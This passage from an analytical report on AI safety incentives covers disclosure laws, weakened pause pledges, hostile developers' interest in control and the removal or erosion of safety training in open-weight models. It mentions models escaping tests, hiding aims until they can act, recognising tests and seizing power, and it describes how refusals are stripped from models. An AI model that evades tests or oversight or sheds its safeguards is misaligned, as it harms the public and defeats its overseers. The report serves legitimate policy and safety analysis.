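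California's penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Fortune reported that the total could reach millions for a severe or long-lasting violation.

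Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that, at minimum, the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. A representative of the California Attorney General's Office told Fortune only that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

These laws also leave the quality of the tests largely to the developer. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. But the frameworks often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a named person with the power to stop a release.

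From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. But the auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

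xAI's lawsuit could undo some of this progress. If the courts accept that forced disclosure violates free speech, similar laws in other states could fall too. A campaigner who spoke to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* thought the company would probably lose.

### Weaker promises to pause

Disclosure improved, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

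Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its competitors did not, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what they do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if other developers take fewer precautions. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its own. One expert on the panel thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

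Developers' behaviour doesn't always match their promises. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models escaped from tests, even though its written commitment had weakened. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and neither offered to go first.

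SB 53 may encourage companies to promise less. It holds developers to their published plans but lets them change those plans, so a company that expects trouble keeping a promise has a reason to remove it first. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and some of the companies cited competition instead.

The change also affects any laggard that starts by copying a leader's framework. If it copied Anthropic's 2026 policy instead of the 2025 version, it would not have to promise to pause unilaterally.

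## Whether indifferent and hostile developers want controllable systems

Customers and regulators give developers little reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. But a misaligned system can also harm the developer that built it, so even a company or government that cares nothing for other people might want to prevent misalignment. The argument has five steps:

1. A developer builds an AI system to achieve an aim of its own, such as profit, military power or destruction.
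2. A misaligned system would pursue other aims, and a powerful one could wreck the developer's plans or escape its control.
3. The developer therefore has a private reason to prevent misalignment, whatever it thinks of everybody else.
4. It can recognise the danger and tell whether a method reduces it.
5. If a method is cheap and works, the developer gains more than it pays, so it adopts the method.

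Preventing misalignment could therefore be worth more than the alignment tax even to an indifferent developer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that companies and nations have an incentive to train AI systems that favour their own interests over other people's. To do that, a system has to follow its owner's instructions.

The argument is convincing for faults that the owner notices, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. It is weaker for aims that a system hides until it can act on them, because the developer sees no sign of the problem.

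### Developers that doubt the risk

How much a developer will pay for a safety method depends on how likely it thinks the danger is. If a company with $10 billion to lose believes it has a 1% chance of losing control of its system, a method that halves that chance is worth up to $50 million to it. If it puts the chance at 0.001%, the same method is worth at most $50,000, less than an eighth of a safety researcher's $425,000 salary.

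The best-documented case of doubt comes from US-China talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

The delegates may not have believed what they said. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". A government that thinks this way might refuse a useful safety method because a rival offered it. Sullivan also said the incoming Trump administration took a much more laissez-faire view and didn't seem particularly interested in continuing the talks.

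Both governments became more worried in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. But officials mainly feared what people could do with such a model, so their alarm is weak evidence that they had started to worry about misalignment.

### Developers that gamble when behind

A developer may accept that its system could escape its control and still deploy it, because losing to a rival seems worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice as a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait and learn more. The most capable version is the most likely to win, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

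In the model, a state that is far behind doesn't cut corners on safety, because it would probably lose anyway, but a state that is close behind will if it sees its rival's victory as a catastrophe.

The table uses invented numbers to show what this means for safety measures. A developer that is behind values a win at 1, a rival's win at −1 and losing control of its own system at −3.

| Option | It wins | Rival wins | It loses control | Value |
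|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful system | 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.80 |
| Hurried system | 40% | 40% | 20% | −0.60 |
| Hurried system with a free safety measure | 45% | 45% | 10% | −0.30 |
| Hurried system with a slow safety measure | 27% | 63% | 10% | −0.66 |

The developer prefers the hurried system to the careful one. It will adopt a measure that halves the chance of losing control if the measure is free, but not if it delays the system enough to cut the developer's chance of winning to 27%. A gambling developer therefore still wants control over its system, but it will tolerate very little alignment tax, especially when the tax is a delay.

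Stafford and colleagues also describe how President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by accident. He gave up some control for a better chance of stopping an invasion.

Military AI creates a similar temptation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's army had tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly specify which decisions people must make.

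### Developers that mistake obedience for alignment

A developer that takes the danger seriously may think it has already dealt with the problem. If its system follows instructions and passes the usual tests, even a free additional safety measure seems to offer no benefit.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a technique that works but isn't reliable enough could create a false impression of safety and make people less cautious. They note that a tiny amount of further training can undo the behaviour that safety training instils. Good test scores can also come from very little training, or from a model that recognises the test.

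Cheap training methods could make this mistake more common, because a developer could raise its scores in an afternoon and stop there. Cheap tests that are hard to fool would help more, because even a selfish developer has a reason to want an accurate answer about its own system, provided it doesn't have to publish the result.

### Developers that want no constraints

A few people might want an AI system to act without any human control, either because they value what it could become or because they want destruction for its own sake. But most people who ask for an "unconstrained" model want one that never refuses them and still does what they ask. Even a group that wanted to cause mass deaths would need its system to follow the plan, since a system with other aims might abandon the attack or report it.

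Society could also lose control of AI even if nobody wants that. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid one.

### Control for the owner and refusals for strangers

These exceptions limit a hostile developer's interest in preventing misalignment but don't remove it. That interest doesn't extend to preventing misuse. A refusal to help make a weapon protects the weapon's victims, so a developer that wants the weapon gains nothing from the refusal, which could even obstruct its own staff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted giving harmful answers even when its designers asked for them, which a hostile developer would not want.

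Hostile developers gain from keeping other people from using their systems. A government that builds an AI system for hacking doesn't want criminals or rival states to use it, so it has good reason to protect the weights and make the system reject outsiders' commands.

The table rates each type of developer's private incentive to adopt four kinds of measure. The ratings are judgements about who benefits and who bears the burden, since nobody has measured these incentives.

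| Developer | Keeping the system under its own control | Testing for hidden aims | Refusing dangerous requests | Protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Strong: it fears harm to itself and others | Strong: it wants to know before release | Strong: it cares about the victims | Strong: thieves could misuse the model |
| Rushed | Strong if the measure costs no time | Moderate: a bad result could delay a release | Moderate: scandals cost customers, but so do mistaken refusals | Moderate: theft helps rivals, but restrictions slow its staff |
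| Indifferent | Moderate: customers complain about faults they can see | Weak: hidden aims cost no sales until an accident | Weak: only lawsuits and headlines matter | Strong if it sells access, none if it publishes the weights |
| Hostile state | Strong: a disobedient weapon threatens its rulers | Strong if its rulers believe in the risk | None for its own staff, some for outsiders | Strong: rivals could copy the system |
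| Hostile group | Moderate: it needs the system to follow the plan but may accept failure | Weak: it has few experts and a short-term aim | None: refusals block its plan | Weak: it probably uses a model that others built |

A control method with a low alignment tax could appeal to every type of developer, while a method that makes systems refuse harmful requests, even with no alignment tax, offers a hostile group nothing. Hostile states matter more than hostile groups because they are far more likely to be able to build a powerful system of their own.

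### What Washington and Beijing want

Recent talks between the United States and China are the best evidence on whether rival governments want control over AI. Each government treats AI as a strategic weapon in competition with the other, though neither is hostile in the sense of intending harm to everyone.

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

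At a White House summit in late September, the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a separate channel for warnings about serious incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no opening date for the channel, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

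The proposed topics match the incentives in the table. Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments gain from keeping AI systems under control and keeping dangerous ones from others, and neither needs to give up using AI against its rivals to do so.

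In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to sharing safety methods.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither side has explained how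 it would work.

An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends satisfies a rule that a person must be involved. Complying with the rule doesn't show whether the system is aligned, so support for the rule doesn't prove that either government would pay for alignment methods.

The US government's position is also mixed. Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also called for care. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. A country trying to keep its lead may hesitate to share methods that make a rival's systems more reliable.

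There is less evidence about Chinese companies than about the Chinese government, because the main developers publish little about their safety tests. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the US and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might not learn about a loss of control in time to warn anyone.

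In the early 1960s, the United States shared control technology with a rival when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to two conditions: both sides clearly gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Many alignment methods meet only the first condition, because training a system to follow its owner's instructions also makes it more useful.

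### When control helps the wrong people

That usefulness is the main objection to giving control methods to everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about future AGI systems that surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, but an AGI aligned with a small group might let that group dominate everyone else. To do that, the group would have to carry out a plan with many steps, which would require a system that reliably follows orders. Alignment methods could make a system that reliable.

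A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can leak the plan. If AI systems could do their jobs, a coup leader would need fewer human supporters, and people who objected would have less power to stop the coup.

Anthropic researchers acknowledged a version of this problem in their 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback from another model instead of from people. They wrote that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung). A developer can replace the list of principles that guides the feedback with any other list.

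A developer can also misuse these methods in far more ways than an ordinary customer can. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to jailbreak it, but training it on new feedback requires permission to adjust it, and altering its internal activity as it runs requires access to the model itself. A hostile developer has all three kinds of access to any model it builds.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative".

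Hostile developers may already have the methods they need to control their systems. Training on human feedback spread years ago, so another small improvement to it would change little. But a method that solves an open problem, such as keeping an agent obedient through months of unsupervised work, would give them a new capability.

A hostile developer with a misaligned system is also dangerous. Coup plotters would have to rely on AI systems to run weapons, communications and surveillance, and would have few loyal people left to monitor those systems. A misaligned system in that position could take power for itself. Better control would reduce that danger but could make the coup more likely to succeed.

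Whether control methods do more good than harm depends on who adopts them. Suppose an indifferent developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster by losing control of its system and a 1% chance of causing one deliberately. A control method that cuts the 20% to 5% lowers its total risk from 21% to 6%. A hostile developer starts with the same 20% risk from losing control, but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster deliberately. The method again cuts the 20% to 5%, but it raises the 10% to 30% because the system now carries out the developer's attacks more reliably, so the total risk rises from 30% to 35%.

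With these invented figures, releasing the method lowers the total risk if there is more than one indifferent developer for every three hostile ones. If the method raised the rate of deliberate disasters to only 20%, it would reduce the risk from hostile developers too.

Funders could also favour methods that are harder to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They also distinguish a system that follows its owner's changing wishes from one that keeps the aims it was first given. The second is harder to redirect towards a coup, but it will be misaligned if those aims were wrong or its owner's aims change. Neither idea would stop a hostile developer, because that developer would choose the system's aims.

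Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in social measures that reduce both risks, including less intense competition, compulsory outside risk assessments and clearer liability for harm. But a hostile government can exempt itself from its own laws. To deny it better control of its AI systems, researchers would have to keep their most powerful methods secret, which would also keep those methods from the indifferent developers that have a self-interested reason to use them.

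## Whether users of open-weight models keep or remove the safety training

Many companies adapt someone else's open-weight model instead of training their own, so a less careful developer can end up with safety measures it never chose. Any safety training from the original developer comes with the weights, so the company adapting the model faces no alignment tax at the start. But adapting a model can weaken its safety training, and some people remove it deliberately.

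### How one release becomes thousands of models

By September 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million models. Many are derivatives, which someone made from an earlier model in one of these ways:

- training it further on examples of a task, such as answering customers' questions
- continuing its pretraining on a large amount of new text
- compressing it, by storing each parameter less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper computers
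- merging its parameters with those of a related model

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models trained further on examples account for 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, models with continued pretraining for 16% and compressed models for 4%. People also modify models that have already been modified, and models changed at least twice account for 7% of downloads.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that in the family trees of 1.86 million models, descriptions tend to get shorter and licences more permissive with each generation. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which only 32% had a stated licence and 14% came with information about their training data. A company that picks a model several generations from the original may have to test it to find out whether the safety training is still there.

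### Deliberate removal

A skilled user can remove a model's safety training cheaply, and people without that skill can download the altered model. Several researchers have counted these models on Hugging Face, where their makers often call them "uncensored".

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The count is too broad to measure deliberate removal of safety training, because it includes an original release, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is the most downloaded model on the list.

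In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University searched the names, tags and descriptions of model repositories for words such as "uncensored". As of 9 September 2025, he had found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold one model. His search terms also included "roleplay", so the count may include models that still refuse dangerous requests.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts altered models separately from compressed copies of them. It lists 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per model, from January 2024 to early March 2026. About 89 new altered models appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 each month over the next four and a half months. GPT-5 sorted the search results and nobody checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

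These totals aren't comparable, but the number of altered models has clearly grown. Sokhansanj saw the growth slow during 2025, but later figures from 10a Labs suggest the slowdown was temporary.

Altered models are still a small part of what people download. The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while one unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Altered repositories with a known count averaged about 5,500 downloads each. One person may account for several downloads, for example by downloading the same model again on a newly rented cloud computer.

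Sokhansanj also put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classification of whether a model had complied matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

The 19.2% partly reflects requests that Chinese rules restrict, such as those about social stability, which unmodified models answered more often. Unmodified models almost never complied with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, while altered models complied more than 75% of the time.

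Most publishers of models with the safety training removed seem to be individuals or small teams. Commercial services rarely offer these altered models. On OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers, Sokhansanj found one altered model among 529. But 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it. Deliberate removal therefore seems to mostly add to the risk of misuse by individuals, and is probably not how most lagging companies get their models.

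A few malicious users can still do serious harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and GPT-5 classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that it is difficult to fully know how people use these models because they run on people's own computers.

### Accidental loss

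Further training can weaken a model's refusals by overwriting them, even when every example is harmless, just as safety training can overwrite general skills. Studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely reduce a model's safety. Screening the data for harmful content doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none.

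Earlier work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary general-purpose data removed part of a model's safety training. The amount removed depends on which harmless examples a developer uses, according to research cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). A company that never tests for refusals wouldn't notice the loss.

Models can lose much of their safety training during work unrelated to safety, such as the reasoning training in the Safety Tax experiment. This may also have happened when DeepSeek trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of its R1 model. The resulting model complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's unsafe requests, while the other four unmodified models averaged about 14%. Unmodified Qwen models refused more often than most, so DeepSeek's training probably caused at least part of the difference.

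Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 12 published models from two small families with their safety-trained originals on 15 public benchmarks. In the Llama family, these models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original.

That average includes a version of Llama from before its safety training and a model whose maker set out to remove its refusals. Without these two, the average loss is 3.3 points, and individual results range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. In the Qwen family, safety did not fall on average, but the models refused more harmless requests.

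Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, so their averages are weak evidence about a typical derivative. The test may also miss some losses, since the deliberately altered model scored only 1.9 points below the original.

To repair the damage, they extracted a pattern associated with safe behaviour from the original model and packaged it as a small file that works on its derivatives without training. The file raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, with little change in refusals of harmless requests. The side effects on harmless requests and general ability were greater in the Qwen family.

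If the method holds up on larger models, the publisher of an open-weight model could release one repair file for everyone who adapts it. They would still have to know about the file and load it. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the repair can withstand someone who wants to undo it.

### Protections built in during pretraining

People can deliberately remove the safety training that developers add after pretraining. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences against tampering, and could make every one comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability.

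Removing dangerous text before pretraining could last longer, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others learned from text that the researchers had filtered as follows:

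1. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept the more than 90% of documents that had too few of these terms to raise concern.
2. The strong filter removed all the other documents, which made up 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage.
3. The weak filter treated the main data in the same way. In the final stage, a small language model read the suspicious documents and removed only those it judged dangerous, or about 5% of the total.

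The filter's small language model used about 0.8% as much computing as training the main model. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of the dangerous material, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Researchers took models pretrained on filtered data and trained them further on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. Most important for careless developers, further training on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly defeated a competing safeguard that the researchers had added after pretraining.

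O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good training data would be the greater obstacle. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering also leaves several gaps:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt.
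- None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.
- Filtering removes facts but doesn't seem to change a model's tendencies, such as whether it tries to help with harmful requests.
- The test questions are a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, and the models are less capable than commercial ones of the same size.

An independent retest of the published models has weakened the main claim. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can vanish or reverse. They ran each test only three times, for fewer than 300 steps, so the result doesn't settle what happens in longer runs. They also trained the models deliberately on the dangerous subject, so the result doesn't contradict the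 finding that the filter's effect survives harmless training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering more durable. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the pretraining data most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

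They then measured how much medical text each model needed in order to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then removal after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
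| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20, and the advantage grew with model size. The model's general predictions barely got worse, although its knowledge of biology, the closest subject, suffered somewhat more. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text for a model of that size. With much more medical training, the suppressed model also lost its lead over finer-grained filtering on medical questions.

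These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies define recovery differently and use different subjects. Neither shows how much training a large commercial model would withstand.

### Defaults, licences and hosting sites

Licences with acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain harmful uses, are replacing licences without such limits, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A company with lawyers has reason to obey these terms, but an anonymous user risks much less by breaking them. These policies also do little to prevent accidental loss of safety training, because a company can follow them and still weaken the model's refusals.

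Hosting sites have done little about altered models. Only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences, and the labeled models remained available. After US lawmakers attended a demonstration of altered models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles compared their availability to a black market, but WNYC pointed out that people can download them openly from Hugging Face and GitHub.

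Taking down a model rarely removes the copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but versions of those models remained elsewhere. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs thinks acting against a few copiers would achieve more than acting against the many people who alter models. Others might take over the copying, though, since much of it is automated.

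Ease of installation also affects what people use. About 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found rely on a single family of altered models, mainly because a popular download service offers it by default. Hosting sites could promote safety the same way by listing the safety-trained version of a model first. They could also run a short refusal test on each derivative and show its score next to the original's, which would warn a company that had accidentally weakened its model's safety training.

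### What a laggard inherits

The table shows what a company gets when it builds on another developer's weights and does no safety work of its own.

| Measure | Does it come with the weights? | What happens to it later |
|---|---|---|
| Training in refusals | Yes, if the company starts from a safety-trained version | Harmless training can weaken it, and a skilled user can remove it |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Yes | Harmless training left it intact in *Deep Ignorance*; its resistance to deliberate training is in dispute |
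| Suppression during pretraining | Yes | Undoing it took about 20 times as much training as undoing filtering, in a small model |
| Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI systems | Yes | The benefit survived later training in helpfulness and safety |
| Repair file for derivatives | No, the company has to load it | It restores some lost refusals |
| Filters for questions and answers | No, they are separate software | The company can leave them out |
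| Monitoring, security and outside tests | No | The company has to provide them for its own system |

Safety measures applied during pretraining work best for developers who are indifferent to safety, because removing them takes effort. Refusal training also takes no effort to keep at first, but these developers have to test their model after each change to know whether it still refuses harmful requests.

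Developers who adapt an open-weight model can inherit only the safety measures its publisher built in, and they often can't tell what those were. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Publishers also can't add filtering to models they have already released, and the unfiltered versions will remain available.

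Publishers have as little commercial reason to filter training data as they have to test for weapons knowledge. The computing needed for filtering is cheap, but customers who need the removed knowledge, such as biology researchers, may choose a competitor's unfiltered model.

There are few publishers to persuade. Judging by figures from 10a Labs, roughly three-quarters of altered models come from four families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. If those four companies filtered their pretraining data, most people who alter or adapt their future models would start with models that had not been trained on the dangerous material. But Alibaba and Mistral may be hard to convince, since they are among the companies for which the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities.

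## When competition cancels the gain from cheaper safety

A developer can adopt a safety measure, keep it in place after release and still be as dangerous as before, because it may respond by building something riskier, which is called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post that analyses the idea mathematically, attributes the classic claim to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously.

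The post suggests, without data, that something similar may already have happened in AI. Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

Competition makes the temptation stronger. A driver gains little by arriving a minute earlier, but a company with a slightly better model may take its rival's customers.

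### Two developers in a race

An invented example shows how competition can cancel a safety improvement completely. Two developers each choose the performance, p, of their next system. Each causes a disaster with probability kp, where k is the danger that comes with each unit of performance. Each wins a prize worth 1 with a probability equal to its share of the total performance. A disaster at either company leaves both with nothing, so the first developer can expect to earn

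(1 − kp₁)(1 − kp₂) × p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

A slightly higher p₁ raises its chance of winning but lowers the chance that there will be anything to win. At the best choice, the proportional gain equals the proportional loss:

1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = k/(1 − kp₁)

Since the developers are alike, they choose the same p, and the left side becomes 1/(2p). That gives 1 − kp = 2kp, so kp = 1/3.

Each developer therefore accepts a 33% risk of causing a disaster, whatever k is. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. If researchers publish a free safety measure that halves k, both developers double their performance and the combined risk stays at 56%.

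This leaves each developer with an expected 22% or so of the prize, whereas if both agreed to build far less capable systems, each could expect nearly half. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90% by building a system nine times as capable.

A measure that only appears to work would do much more harm. Suppose both developers believe it has halved k, when it has changed nothing. They double their performance, each developer's real risk rises to 67%, and the combined risk rises to 89%.

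### Developers at the performance ceiling

The example lets performance rise without limit. In practice, a developer has a performance ceiling, the highest performance it can reach with its present means, however much risk it accepts. If the ceiling is 1, both developers reach it when k falls to 1/3. After that, taking more risk can't improve their performance, so any further fall in k lowers their risk. At k = 0.1, each has a 10% risk and the combined risk is 19%.

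More careful developers reach the ceiling later. If a developer loses D in a disaster on top of the prize, perhaps because it cares about the victims or expects lawsuits, the same steps give kp = 1/(3 + 4D). With D = 1, each developer accepts a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. The table compares a careless pair (D = 0) with a careful pair (D = 1).

| Danger per unit of performance (k) | Careless pair: performance | Careless pair: combined risk | Careful pair: performance | Careful pair: combined risk |
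|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 56% | 0.36 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 36% | 0.71 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 19% | 1 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Halving k from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the careless pair's risk by about 20 percentage points but doesn't change the careful pair's risk. By the time k reaches 0.1, even the careful developers want to build the most capable system they can, so their caution no longer makes a difference.

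Robert Trager and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model, explains that each company faces a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could keep its old performance and be safer, or use some of the improvement to compete harder.

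In the model, safety improvements may help most with companies that care little about safety, because those companies already take as much risk as they can, or close to it. Companies that care somewhat have room to take more risk, and only very large improvements are guaranteed to make them safer. This is a good argument for aiming cheap safety measures at the least careful developers, who are least able to offset the gain by taking more risk.

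In Trager's model, an improvement can even raise the total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Stafford and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model of two rival states. Making a technology safer can at first increase the risk, because a state that would have waited or used a weaker version now deploys a stronger one. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower when each state sees the other's victory as a catastrophe, because such rivals are already willing to deploy the riskiest version.

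The ceiling also explains why risk compensation varies between activities. *Notes on risk compensation* contrasts American stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race, with commercial flying, where a reckless pilot would save passengers only a few minutes. Safer aircraft at first led to more crashes because people began to fly regularly, which nobody would have done in something as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer. A company competing to build the most capable AI system probably resembles the racing driver, while one that sells a chatbot for booking appointments is more like the pilot.

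The same post shows that a developer can offset safety improvements even without a rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lone developer values its present situation at 1 and a successful system at p more, so it maximises (1 − kp)(1 + p), where kp is the risk. At k = 1, it builds nothing and the risk is zero. At k = 0.5, it builds a system with a 25% risk, and at k = 0.25, one with a 37.5% risk. By lowering k, safety research has led the developer to start a project it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

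The main weakness in the case for helping developers at the ceiling is that the ceiling can rise. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement might help researchers raise it, which would bring back some risk compensation. If k falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the ceiling rises from 1 to 2, each careless developer's risk stays at 20%. AI developers also keep gaining computing power and better training methods, so a safety measure may have to improve continually to hold the risk steady.

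### Cheaper computing for some or all developers

Funders can also help less careful developers by giving them computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what happens to safety when computing gets cheaper. Each developer divides the computing it buys between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), which produce

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so s = 4 means a 4 in 5 chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ represents the alignment tax. A high θ means that each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe, while θ = 0 means that performance has no effect on safety.

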